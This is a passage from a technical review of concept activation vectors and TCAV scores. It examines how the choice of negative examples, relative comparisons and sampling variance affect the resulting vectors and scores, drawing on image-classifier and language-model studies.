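The concepts came from derm7pt, another set of lesion images, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts. A feature such as vascular structures (visible blood vessels) could be labelled regular, irregular or absent. Nicolson and colleagues added labels for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which could mislead the model. For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 CAVs with different random seeds. They based the exercise on a skin-cancer study by Yan and colleagues, which did not make clear what was used as negatives.

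With random negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Nicolson and colleagues therefore switched to images labelled "absent", which raised the accuracy to 60–75%. The classifiers for corners, borders and rulers reached 80–90%, perhaps because these are simpler to detect.

Contamination may explain the poor result with random negatives. These were presumably other skin lesions, since everyday photos would have been easy to tell apart from the positives. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the margin over guessing fell from 17.5 to 7.5 points. By the formula above, contamination would explain this drop if about 57% of the random lesions passed for positives. Regular and irregular vessels cannot each appear in 57% of the images if each image has only one label. But if the classifier for regular vessels also accepts irregular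 ones, both kinds count as contamination, and the figure becomes more plausible.

The similarities between the CAVs suggest that it did accept both. Nicolson and colleagues expected opposed concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, to have negative similarities, or at least to be less similar to each other than to other concepts. With "absent" images as negatives, the opposed concepts were often the most similar. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures, and a zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

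Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. The CAVs trained with random negatives were too inaccurate, and those trained with concept-absent negatives did not seem to represent their labels.

The TCAV scores did not reveal this. They did not differ qualitatively between the two kinds of negatives, and for many concepts they were consistent across layers. The irregular and atypical features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. In this study, changing the negatives changed what the CAVs meant but did not reverse the importance of any concept. TCAV scores should also not be trusted just because they look sensible, since these came from CAVs that Nicolson and colleagues themselves rejected.

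### Why opposed concepts became similar

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels became similar because they shared a negative set. As support, they cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who showed that changing the whole set of example images affects CAVs but did not change the negatives alone.

This could happen, for example, in a layer with two units. The first measures how regular the vessels are, and the second measures whether vessels are visible. Images with regular vessels are at (1, 0), and images with irregular vessels are at (−1, 0).

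| Negative set | Mean activation | CAV for "regular" | CAV for "irregular" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between regular and irregular | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| A third each of regular, irregular and absent | (0, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Absent only | (0, −3) | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 0.8 |

The positives are the same in every row, but the two CAVs go from pointing in exactly opposite directions to pointing in similar ones. When the negatives have no vessels, both CAVs mostly represent the presence of vessels. The second row also fits the study's finding that the pattern disappeared with random negatives, since a random set of lesions would contain all three kinds.

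If the negatives are at (0, −*d*), the cosine similarity is (*d*² − 1)/(*d*² + 1). The reported value of 0.11 corresponds to *d* = 1.12, so in this setup the images without vessels need to be only slightly further from the midpoint than the two kinds of vessels are. A modest effect would therefore be enough to produce the reported value, though the calculation doesn't prove that the hypothesis is right.

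A positive similarity may be reasonable, because regular and irregular vessels are both vessels. The CAV may fairly represent "regular vessels as opposed to no vessels", and it misleads only if an analyst reads it as "regular as opposed to irregular vessels". To capture the second contrast, the negatives should be images of irregular vessels, which would make it a relative CAV.

CAVs that share a negative set are not always similar. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes vectors for 500 concepts in the language model Gemma 3 27B. Each vector is the model's activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, minus the mean activation for a fixed set of 100 unrelated nouns. The vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.032, probably because ordinary nouns resemble the concepts, so their mean lies among the concepts and not off to one side, as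 in the first row of the table.

CAVs can also be similar because they share a sample of negatives, even if that sample has no special position in activation space. Suppose an analyst draws three random sets of 50 images from one pool and trains two CAVs, using a different set as the positives for each and the third set as the negatives for both. Neither CAV represents a concept, because its positives and negatives come from the same pool. But both CAVs include the same negative mean, so they share its random error. If they are difference-of-means vectors in a layer with many units, their cosine similarity is about 0.5.

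Shared negatives weaken one of the findings in *Probing the Probes*. The paper reports an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between the ordinary CAVs and the CAVs trained on lookalikes, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". It interprets the 0.62 as a sign that ordinary CAVs rely heavily on spurious correlations. But each ordinary CAV shared its negatives with its lookalike CAV, and the ordinary classifier had also picked the lookalikes. Both facts would raise the similarity even without spurious correlations. The 74% accuracy is better evidence because it comes from held-out images of the real objects.

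### Matched negatives and edited pairs

Labels guarantee only that the negatives lack the concept. To remove other differences between the negatives and the positives, an analyst can use matched negatives, like the plain T-shirts that PAIR recommends.

A simple form of matching is to balance the classes. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) used the same number of images of each class in every concept set for its tests on pictures of clothes with different textures. If the spiral textures had appeared mostly on T-shirts, a CAV for "spiral" would partly have meant "T-shirt".

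The negative that most closely matches an image is an edited copy of it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) makes such pairs for a generative model. The researchers had a language model write 100 short image descriptions per concept, generated an image from each, and edited the image in two opposite directions. They also made pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The concept vector is the average difference within the pairs. Because both images in a pair are edited, traces that any edit leaves should largely cancel out. If the researchers had compared edited images with the originals, the vector could have partly captured those traces instead of the concept.

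Pairing each positive with a similar negative reduces the noise in the CAV. The formula stays the same, because averaging the differences within pairs gives the same result as subtracting the two means. In the three-unit example, random photos have a variance of 9 on the outdoor axis. With 100 positives and 100 unrelated negatives, both with this variance, the CAV's outdoor component would have a standard error of about 0.42. If each positive has a negative with the same scenery, the error on that axis disappears.

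Pahde and colleagues used such pairs to find the true concept direction for the tests mentioned in the last section. They inserted timestamps into images of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed parts of artificial birds, then compared each image's activations with and without the concept. Difference-of-means vectors were closer to the true direction than those from support vector machines at all 13 convolutional layers of one network, although the support vector machines separated the two sets better. Choosing a CAV by its accuracy would again have meant choosing the worse one.

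Outside such experiments, analysts often can't make edited pairs. Pfau and colleagues say the best possible CAV is the single direction that best fits all the differences between the activations of edited and unedited images, but that editing the images usually isn't feasible. Changing a photo's contrast is easy, but making regular blood vessels irregular without changing the rest of the lesion is much harder.

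Even perfect pairs don't guarantee a good CAV, because the concept may shift the activations in a different direction for each image. Pfau and colleagues measured how well one direction could reproduce the differences at four layers. They report an accuracy of 37–84% for contrast in images of lymph-node tissue and 24–44% for textures on clothes. The formula they print seems to measure what the direction misses instead of what it captures, so the exact figures are uncertain. Either way, one direction was far from enough at most layers.

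Matching negatives to positives also narrows what a vector represents. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) build vectors that push a language model from one word towards another. To push it from "treasury" to "bank", they give the model two lists of clues and ask it to guess a word from each. Both lists contain "money" and "finance", but the positive list adds "teller" and "account", and the negative one adds "bonds" and "reserve". The shared clues should cancel out, so the vector represents what distinguishes a bank from a treasury and leaves out most of what makes it a financial institution. A direction for "bank" in general would need broader negatives.

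Good matches are hard to produce. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and their filters kept only about 130. Among other things, the filters removed lists that gave the answer away and pairs whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens. Without the length filter, the vector could have partly represented list length.

The best test of matched negatives would keep the positives fixed and change only the negatives. The skin-lesion study, which compared random with concept-absent negatives, seems to be the only one that has done this for CAVs. *Probing the Probes* lists training with hard negatives (those a classifier easily mistakes for the concept) as future work.

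In the closest experiment, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trained a text encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, to place matching answers close together, and varied only the negatives. The random negatives were answers to different questions, and the hard negatives were answers to the same question as the positives.

| Training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
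| None | 0.679 |
| Positive pairs only | 0.650 |
| Positive pairs and random negatives | 0.705 |
| Positive pairs and hard negatives | 0.759 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Hard negatives improved the encoder about three times as much as random ones did, and training without negatives made it worse. The experiment supports the general idea, but it involved training a whole network, whereas fitting a CAV only finds a direction in an unchanged network, so the size of the benefit may be different for CAVs.

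How many matched negatives an analyst needs depends on the type of CAV. In *Probing the Probes*, classifiers became more accurate with more training images, but difference-of-means vectors did not. The researchers suggest that averaging limits the influence of single counterexamples. If an analyst replaces one of 50 random photos with a plain swatch, the negative mean shifts by only 2% of the difference between the two images' activations, so a difference-of-means vector needs most of its negatives to be matched. A classifier may give the swatch much more weight, because the swatch is hard to tell from the positives.

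### Using no negatives

The last option is to use no negatives and average the activations of the positives. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, did this with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to detect abusive posts. For each concept, such as "explicit anti-Asian abuse", they made several CAVs, each the mean activation of a different random selection of example posts. According to a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Nejadgholi and colleagues left out negatives so that the result would not depend on which random ones they chose.

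Their vectors avoid that problem, but they still have a contrast. Subtracting nothing is the same as subtracting the zero vector, so the CAV points from the origin of the activation space to the concept examples. The origin is where every unit outputs zero, and there is no reason to think it represents a neutral text or image.

A positive-only vector is an ordinary difference-of-means vector plus the mean of the background:

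*m*(positive) = ( *m*(positive) − *m* ) + *m*.

For the striped swatches and random photos, this is (4, 5, 0) = (3, 4, −3) + (1, 1, 3). The second part is the same for every concept and contains no information about stripes. If it is large, it makes the positive-only vectors of all concepts similar. Suppose two concepts each differ from the background mean by a distance of 1, in perpendicular directions, and the background mean has a length of 10 and is perpendicular to both. Their difference-of-means vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0, but their positive-only vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, subtracting the mean for 100 nouns removes most of this shared part, including whatever the words "Tell me about" contribute.

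The shared part matters less when the aim is to compare two concepts, as it was for Nejadgholi and colleagues. Their classifiers, trained on pre-pandemic posts, recognised explicit anti-Asian abuse better than implicit abuse, and the researchers wanted to know whether the classifiers' sensitivities to the two concepts could explain this. For any given post, the background mean adds the same amount to both sensitivities, so the difference between them stays the same as long as the vectors aren't rescaled to length 1. The TCAV score is less robust because it depends only on how many sensitivities are positive. If the amount added is large enough to change their signs, it can push both concepts' scores towards 0 or towards 1.

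## Comparing one concept with another

A relative CAV, such as one for regular blood vessels with irregular ones as negatives, represents the difference between two concepts. Its TCAV score therefore means something different from the score of a CAV that uses random photos as negatives.

### Rivals as negatives

In the simplest version Kim and colleagues describe, the analyst collects examples of two concepts, *C* and *D*, and trains the usual linear classifier to separate them. The CAV points from *D* towards *C*, and an image's position along it is supposed to show which concept the image is closer to. With three or more concepts, such as stripes, dots and meshes, the analyst uses each in turn as the positive set and the others together as the negative set.

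Kim and colleagues proposed this comparison for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs tend to overlap. With random photos as negatives, both CAVs would contain much of what distinguishes pictures of hair from other pictures, making it hard to tell whether a network is sensitive to the colour.

An early draft of their paper had "relative concept importance testing" in its title. In it, they argued for comparing a few concepts at a time instead of ranking every possible one. For example, an analyst might ask whether a network relied more on gender or on surgical scrubs to recognise a doctor.

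The draft also illustrates how negative examples shape a CAV. Kim and colleagues sorted photos of corgis by their similarity to the CAV for "striped". The photos at the top contained striped objects, such as vertical blinds in the background. Those at the bottom had checked or knitted patterns, rather than no pattern. They attribute this to training "striped" against checked and knitted images, which made the vector point away from those patterns as well as towards stripes.

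### Stripes, colours and diseased retinas

The published paper uses relative CAVs in many experiments besides the one on zebras. The results mostly matched common sense. For example, red mattered for fire engines, and Siberian huskies mattered for dogsleds.

The draft measured importance by adding the CAV to each photo's activations and counting how often the probability of the class rose. Yellow influenced "cab" more than any other colour, as expected, but red was important for "cucumber". Kim and colleagues thought this was because many cucumber photos also showed tomatoes or carrots.

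Kim and colleagues' medical experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photos of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). The concepts were signs that doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with that grade scored high, and an unrelated sign scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also scored fairly high. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which is some independent evidence that the score reflected a real flaw. The doctor whom the researchers consulted wanted the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight at grade 1.

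### The algebra of relative CAVs

If the CAV is a difference-of-means vector, then

*v*(*C*, *D*) = *m*(*C*) − *m*(*D*).

As with striped and random photos, swapping the two sets reverses the vector, so a TCAV score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. This holds for trained classifiers too.

A relative CAV is also the difference between two ordinary ones. If *R* is a set of random photos, subtracting its mean from both terms changes nothing:

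*v*(*C*, *D*) = [ *m*(*C*) − *m*(*R*) ] − [ *m*(*D*) − *m*(*R*) ] = *v*(*C*, *R*) − *v*(*D*, *R*).

The imaginary layer with units for stripes, frame-filling texture and outdoor scenery shows this. The striped swatches and random photos have the same means as before, and the dotted swatches, which represent the other concept, have a mean of (1, 5, 0).

| Comparison | Calculation | CAV |
|---|---|---|
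| Striped against random | (4, 5, 0) − (1, 1, 3) | (3, 4, −3) |
| Dotted against random | (1, 5, 0) − (1, 1, 3) | (0, 4, −3) |
| Striped against dotted | (4, 5, 0) − (1, 5, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |

Subtracting the second CAV from the first gives the third. The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.86, almost entirely because both kinds of swatch fill the frame and lack scenery. Those shared features cancel in the third, as they do with matched negatives.

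The subtraction works only if both ordinary CAVs use the same random set. With two different sets of 50 photos, and a variance of 9 on the outdoor axis, the difference between the sets' means would add an error of about 0.6 on that axis. The subtraction also fails if the analyst first scales the CAVs to length 1, because the shared features then no longer have the same size in both. In this example, the result would be about 15 degrees from the true relative CAV.

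The subtraction is only approximate for trained classifiers, because each one adjusts to the scatter of its own two sets. Shared features also may not cancel, since correlations between units can reintroduce frame-filling into the comparison.

### What a relative score can show

Conceptual sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV, so sensitivities subtract in the same way. As long as the vectors are not rescaled, a zebra photo's sensitivity to "striped against dotted" is its sensitivity to "striped against random" minus its sensitivity to "dotted against random". The relative TCAV score is therefore the fraction of zebra photos whose sensitivity to "striped against random" is larger than their sensitivity to "dotted against random".

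The relative score depends on which concept's sensitivity is larger in each photo, so it is not the difference between the two ordinary TCAV scores. If stripes and dots both score 1 against random photos, that difference is 0, but the relative score could still be anything from 0 to 1.

A high relative score also doesn't mean that stripes raise the class score. Suppose the layer has a fourth unit, which detects dots and outputs 0 for striped swatches and 3 for dotted ones. The relative CAV is now (3, 0, 0, −3), so a photo's sensitivity is three times the stripe unit's effect on the zebra score minus three times the dot unit's effect.

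| Effect of the stripe unit | Effect of the dot unit | Sensitivity to "striped against dotted" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | −1 | 3 |
| −1 | −2 | 3 |

If each pattern had the same effect in every zebra photo, the TCAV score would be 1 in every row, even though both patterns help the class in the first row, stripes have no effect in the second, and both patterns harm the class in the third. A network that ignored stripes but took dots as a sign of a leopard would fit the second row.

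Conversely, two concepts can both matter and show no relative effect. In PAIR's film-review example, mentions of acting mattered but swapping "actor" for "actress" did not, possibly because both words raise the score about equally. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that their effects are equal, though, because only 28 sentences mention acting in any form, so the set with "actor" can be no larger than that.

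### Adding or removing a rival

When the negative set combines two rivals, *D* and *E*, its mean is a weighted average of theirs. If a fraction *a* of the negatives show *D*, then

*v*(*C*, *D* and *E*) = *a* *v*(*C*, *D*) + (1 − *a*) *v*(*C*, *E*).

Suppose a zebra photo has a sensitivity of 2 to stripes, 4 to zigzags and −3 to dots, each measured with the same random photos as negatives.

| Rivals | Calculation | Sensitivity to "striped" |
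|---|---|---|
| Zigzags | 2 − 4 | −2 |
| Dots | 2 − (−3) | 5 |
| Zigzags and dots in equal numbers | 2 − 0.5 | 1.5 |

If all the zebra photos had these values, adding dotted images to the zigzag negatives would raise the TCAV score for "striped" from 0 to 1 once the dotted images made up more than two sevenths of the negatives. The score can therefore depend on how many images of each rival concept are used.

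If every concept is compared with all the others and the sets are the same size, each CAV is proportional to the concept's mean minus the mean of all the concepts, so the CAVs add up to zero. The sensitivities of any photo then add up to zero as well. Unless they are all exactly zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative, so the TCAV scores of *M* concepts add up to between 1 and *M* − 1, however helpful or harmful the concepts are as a group.

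This could also explain the red cucumbers. In some of their colour experiments, Kim and colleagues trained red against yellow, green and blue. If they did so here, and blue counts strongly against "cucumber" while the other three colours have no effect, then red, yellow and green would all score high. The tomatoes may still be the reason, but comparing red with random photos would test this better.

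The retina results should be interpreted with similar caution. Even if all the signs had raised the score for grade 4, at least one would have had a negative relative sensitivity in each photo. A low score for the unrelated sign shows that it mattered less than the others, but not whether it had any effect. Kim and colleagues used trained classifiers, for which the sum is not exactly zero, but their relative scores still can't show whether a sign raises the score on its own.

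### Random and rival comparisons in Captum

The Captum library runs both types of comparison with the same function. The user lists the concepts that a classifier should separate, and a set of random photos counts as one more concept. With three or more concepts, Captum's default classifier follows the method described in scikit-learn's *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, which trains a separate classifier for each concept against all the others.

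Captum's image tutorial first compares "striped" with two random sets, then with zigzagged and dotted images together. The second comparison uses 120 striped images and 240 zigzagged and dotted ones. The tutorial prints TCAV scores for the random comparisons, along with a "magnitude" for each.

| Negatives for "striped" | Layer | TCAV score | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| First random set | inception4c | 1.00 | 1.75 |
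| First random set | inception4d | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| First random set | inception4e | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| Second random set | inception4c | 0.98 | 1.97 |
| Second random set | inception4d | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Second random set | inception4e | 0.98 | 1.17 |

The tutorial compares stripes with zigzags and dots only in a chart, where "striped" scores very high at all three layers and the other two concepts score lower. Stripes also do well against random photos, but their TCAV score there is already 1.00, the maximum, so we can't tell from these results whether they do better or worse against other concepts.

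The magnitudes don't solve this, because they are hard to compare. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* defines magnitude as the positive share of the total sensitivity, which would lie between 0 and 1. The code instead averages the sensitivities and doesn't scale the CAVs to length 1. A classifier with larger weights therefore produces a larger magnitude even if its direction is the same. So the drop from 2.20 to 1.08 at one layer doesn't mean that stripes were half as important with the second random set.

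The tutorial calls stripes "an essential concept in predicting zebra" based on the comparison with zigzags and dots. That conclusion needs the random comparisons, because the rival comparison shows only that stripes matter more than the other two patterns. It could easily give the impression that zigzags don't matter. In an example Li describes, with random photos as negatives, both "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the significance test for zebras, while "dotted" failed. That example used Inception V3, and GoogLeNet may behave differently, but the two results are consistent if zigzags help and stripes help more.

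Captum's text tutorial tests whether a network that rates film reviews responds to positive adjectives. It compares the adjectives with five sets of random fragments from poems, used as "neutral" negatives, but not with a rival concept. The concept scores consistently high for three positive sentences and relatively low for three negative ones. With three sentences in each group, a score can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The tutorial again shows the scores only in charts.

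The negatives also differ from the positives in punctuation. To keep the context neutral, the tutorial surrounds each adjective with full stops, as in ". . so good . . .", whereas the poem fragments consist mostly of words. A classifier could separate the two sets by punctuation alone. Negative adjectives surrounded by full stops would be a better contrast, since the two sets would then differ much less in punctuation. But the result would be a relative CAV, and a high score could mean that the network responds to "terrible" and ignores "lovely".

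### Vectors built from the boundary

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) proposes a method that works only for pairs of concepts. A flat boundary may not separate a concept from its absence, but Walker considers this less of a problem for two distinct concepts. Where the two sets of activations come close together, the method pairs examples of one concept with their nearest neighbours in the other. It then takes the direction from one member of each pair to the other and finds a single vector that aligns well with all these directions. Examples far from the other concept have no influence, much as in a support vector machine.

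Walker tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept. In almost all cases, moving the activations along a boundary vector raised the score of the target digit faster than moving them along an ordinary relative CAV, and lowered the score of the other digit more. Part of this difference could be due to the vectors' lengths, because the formula for this measure doesn't put them on a common scale. In a second test, which avoids that problem, Walker moved the activations of zeros until the network classified them as twos. Boundary vectors needed a smaller change, even for zeros far from the boundary, so they hadn't merely fitted the few examples used to make them.

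Boundary vectors also differed more from one rival to another. The vector from 6 to 0 was unlike the one from 7 to 0, while the vectors from 7 to 0 and from 9 to 0 were similar. Walker suggests this reflects how one would redraw the digits, since a 7 and a 9 need similar changes to become a 0 and a 6 needs different ones.

Another experiment tested whether relative vectors add up. For three digits, the vector between the first and second plus the vector between the second and third should resemble the vector between the first and third. Walker counted the sum as a success if it was closer to that vector than to any of the seven alternatives. Both methods succeeded in most cases, but boundary vectors succeeded much more often.

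Difference-of-means vectors would pass this test every time if one measured closeness by cosine similarity, because the middle term cancels:

[ *m*(1) − *m*(2) ] + [ *m*(2) − *m*(3) ] = *m*(1) − *m*(3).

They would pass even in a network with random weights, so passing is weak evidence about how a network organises its concepts. Walker compared boundary vectors only with classifier-based CAVs, not with this simpler method.

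Digits are also an easy case, because the network was trained to separate them. Stripes and dots are not usually classes that the network was trained to separate, and their activations may overlap more. Walker found that both kinds of vector had less influence where the boundary between two digits was more complicated. In a larger image network, the later layers had fewer boundary pairs, which leaves fewer examples for fitting the vectors. Walker found that the vectors still represented the relationships between concepts well.

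### Relative vectors in later work

More recent methods often use other concepts as negatives without calling the result relative. *ConEx* does this, and uses a difference of means rather than a trained classifier on the grounds that it is more robust to small changes. But the method finds the concepts for a class automatically, so each vector depends on what else the search found. If the search splits "grass" into "short grass" and "long grass", the negatives for "short grass" will include the very similar "long grass", and the vectors for all the other concepts will change too.

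In language models, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) both build each concept vector from 20 sentences that express the concept and 20 that express a contrasting one. The second study does this for 500 abstract concepts. People wrote the first pairs of sentences, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rest. For a simpler set of concepts, both studies use general negatives instead of rival ones, subtracting the mean activation of a list of baseline words.

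Some names in the larger set leave out half of the contrast. "Deterministic vs probabilistic algorithms" mentions both sides, but "betrayal" and "appreciation" mention only one, although their vectors also have a contrasting concept. Both studies concern introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. Adding the "betrayal" vector to a model's activations pushes the model towards betrayal and away from whatever the other 20 sentences expressed. If the model detects the change, it may be responding to either part of it.

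## How much depends on which random images are drawn

Two analysts can use the same striped photos and the same pool of random photos and get different CAVs, because each draws different negatives from the pool. The background distribution is the same for both, so the difference between their vectors is sampling error. In early tests, this error could be very large. Using more negatives or a better method of computing the CAV reduces it.

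### Ten sets of random photos

In an early controlled test for a Cambridge master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) measured how much stripes matter to the zebra class of Inception v3. The test used 50 striped textures and ten negative sets of 50 random ImageNet photos each. Martin split the images in ten different ways, each time holding back about a third for testing. Combining every negative set with every split gave 100 CAVs for each layer and method.

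The ten splits gave similar TCAV scores when the negative set stayed the same, but changing the negative set could shift the scores a lot. The table gives the average score over all 100 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. Layer mixed9 is closer to the network's output than mixed6.

| How Martin computed the CAV | mixed6 | mixed9 |
|---|---|---|
| One support vector machine, 50 negatives | 0.83 (0.054) | 0.48 (0.284) |
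| Average of 100 support vector machines, 50 negatives | 0.85 (0.021) | 0.45 (0.166) |
| Difference of means, 50 negatives | 0.87 (0.012) | 0.56 (0.085) |
| Difference of means, 500 negatives | 0.87 (0.010) | 0.56 (0.042) |

With the standard method, an analyst who ran the test once in mixed9 could easily have got a score of 0.2, suggesting that stripes count against "zebra", or 0.75, suggesting that they count in its favour.

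Some of this spread came from randomness in the training. The standard code fits the support vector machine by stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps through the examples in random order and may stop before it finds the best boundary. Martin found that it could produce surprisingly different CAVs from identical images. Averaging 100 classifiers trained on the same images removes most of this noise, and in mixed9 it removed about two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The randomness of the training therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of negatives, which mattered much more than the split.

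Using the difference of means, which involves no random training, halved the remaining standard deviation in mixed9. Using 500 negatives instead of 50 halved it again. If the negatives had been the only remaining source of variation, ten times as many should have divided the standard deviation by about 3.2. The splits probably explain part of the difference, because they also changed which 34 of the 50 striped images Martin used to compute the CAV.

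Results for other concepts were less consistent. Martin tested the importance of "grassland" for the class "lion" with five negative sets and five splits. In mixed10, the last layer tested, the score's standard deviation was 0.295 with 50 negatives and still 0.258 with 500. In mixed9, the average score was 0.84 with the difference of means and 0.38 with logistic regression, with standard deviations of only 0.072 and 0.120. Both methods gave fairly repeatable scores in mixed9, but one score implied that grassland helps and the other that it hurts, so a small spread does not prove that a score is right.

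### Comparing the directions

TCAV scores measure the stability of a CAV only indirectly. *FastCAV* compared the vectors themselves by keeping 60 images of each concept fixed, drawing 30 sets of 60 random ImageNet images, and averaging the cosine similarity between the resulting CAVs. The table shows six of the paper's networks, including several much newer than Inception v3. A FastCAV vector has the same direction as the difference of means.

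| Network | Difference of means | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

A similarity of 0.34 means the vectors are about 70 degrees apart, even though they were computed from the same concept images. Part of the gap between the columns again comes from randomness in training the support vector machines. The two methods classified images about equally well, with average accuracies between 81% and 95%, so an analyst who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the instability.

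Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, redrew the negatives ten times for "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle". The average similarity was between 0.59 and 0.86 in two image models and two text models. They used trained classifiers, like those in the right-hand column above, but usually had 200 examples in each set, which may explain part of the improvement. They take these figures as evidence of high robustness, which seems generous for the lowest figure, equivalent to an angle of 54 degrees.

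### Averaging over several draws

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) tried to make CAVs more consistent by changing how they are trained. They tested each CAV by using it to search for images. A CAV for "fins", for example, should rank photos of sharks near the top, and its recall is the percentage of the shark photos it finds. They repeated each search with 50 random seeds, which changed the negatives. For "tail" in VGG16, an older image classifier, the recall of cat photos ranged from 18% to 86%.

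To build their adversarial CAV, they first alter every concept and random example slightly, in the direction that raises the network's score for the class it already predicts. This is meant to move the concept and random sets further apart. They then train ten linear classifiers on different random examples and average the classifiers' weights.

The table gives the mean recall in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column is the original standard deviation divided by √10, the value expected if averaging ten independent results were the only change.

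| Network and concept | Ordinary CAV | Adversarial CAV | Expected from averaging alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 18.4 (11.1) | 76.8 (3.4) | 3.5 |
| VGG16, tail | 51.9 (20.9) | 80.6 (6.4) | 6.6 |
| ResNet18, fins | 43.9 (19.3) | 62.3 (6.0) | 6.1 |
| ResNet18, tail | 67.3 (14.8) | 77.1 (4.2) | 4.7 |
| AlexNet, fins | 36.9 (22.2) | 64.7 (11.0) | 7.0 |

In four of the five rows, averaging could explain the whole gain in consistency. The calculation is rough, because Soni and colleagues averaged the classifiers rather than their recall rates. They report that going from 10 classifiers to 100 brought no further gain, which suggests that the classifiers shared some errors. But they didn't test averaging without the adversarial step, so their results can't show that the step made CAVs more consistent.

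The adversarial step may also change what the vector represents. Altering a photo of a fin so that the network is more confident it sees a shark could turn a CAV for "fins" into one for "shark". This would improve recall, because the test counts sharks, not visible fins.

### Why the variance falls as 1/*N*

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how quickly the sampling error shrinks as the number of negatives, *N*, grows. They keep the *n* concept examples fixed and draw the negatives independently from the background distribution. They define a CAV's variability as the sum of the variances of its entries, which is zero only if every draw of *N* negatives gives the same vector.

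For the difference of means, the covariance formula from Schnoor and colleagues already gives the answer. With the concept images fixed, only the negatives' term is left, and

variability = tr(Σ₀) / *N*,

where tr(Σ₀) is the background's variance added up over all the units. This is exact for any *N*. Doubling the number of negatives halves the variability.

Logistic regression is harder, because each negative's influence depends on the boundary, which depends on all the other negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau make four assumptions:

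- The background surrounds the concept's mean, as in Owen's theorem.
- The classifier's offset falls at the right rate to balance the growing number of negatives.
- The CAV approaches some fixed vector *β*∞ as negatives are added.
- Extreme activations are rare enough, which is true of any layer with bounded outputs.

They then prove that √*N* (*β*_N − *β*∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, where *β*_N is the CAV from *N* negatives. With many negatives, the CAV is therefore scattered around *β*∞ with a covariance of about Σ/*N*. (Strictly, this step needs a further technical condition, which rules out rare but enormous errors.) Because of the third assumption, the theorem shows only how fast the CAV converges if it converges, not whether it does.

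The matrix Σ depends on the same exponential tilting as Owen's limit. A background photo *z* gets the weight *W* = *e*^(*β*∞·(*z* − *x̄*)), where *x̄* is the concept's mean. If *m* is the weighted mean of the background, then

Σ = *H*⁻¹ *V* *H*⁻¹, with *V* = E₀[ *W*² (*z* − *m*)(*z* − *m*)ᵀ ] and *H* = E₀[ *W* (*z* − *m*)(*z* − *m*)ᵀ ] + (*λ*/*A*) *I*.

Here *λ* is the penalty strength, and *A* is a constant that comes from the offset. Because *V* contains the squared weights, the few random photos that most resemble the concept can cause most of the noise.

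A layer with one unit shows how much this can matter. Suppose the background follows a standard normal distribution, the concept's mean is *d* standard deviations above the background's, and there is no penalty. The formula gives a variance of (1 + *d*²) *e*^(*d*²) / *N*. The table shows how many negatives are needed to reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the CAV's size.

| Distance *d* | Logistic regression without a penalty | Difference of means |
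|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 540 | 100 |
| 2 | about 6,800 | 25 |
| 3 | about 900,000 | 11 |

The variance falls as 1/*N* for both methods, but it differs greatly between them at the same *N*. A concept that stands out from the background is easier for the difference of means and much harder for unpenalised logistic regression, which depends on the rare random photos that resemble the concept. A penalty limits the problem by stopping the tilting early. This fits Wenkmann and Garreau's finding that a stronger penalty made CAVs less variable.

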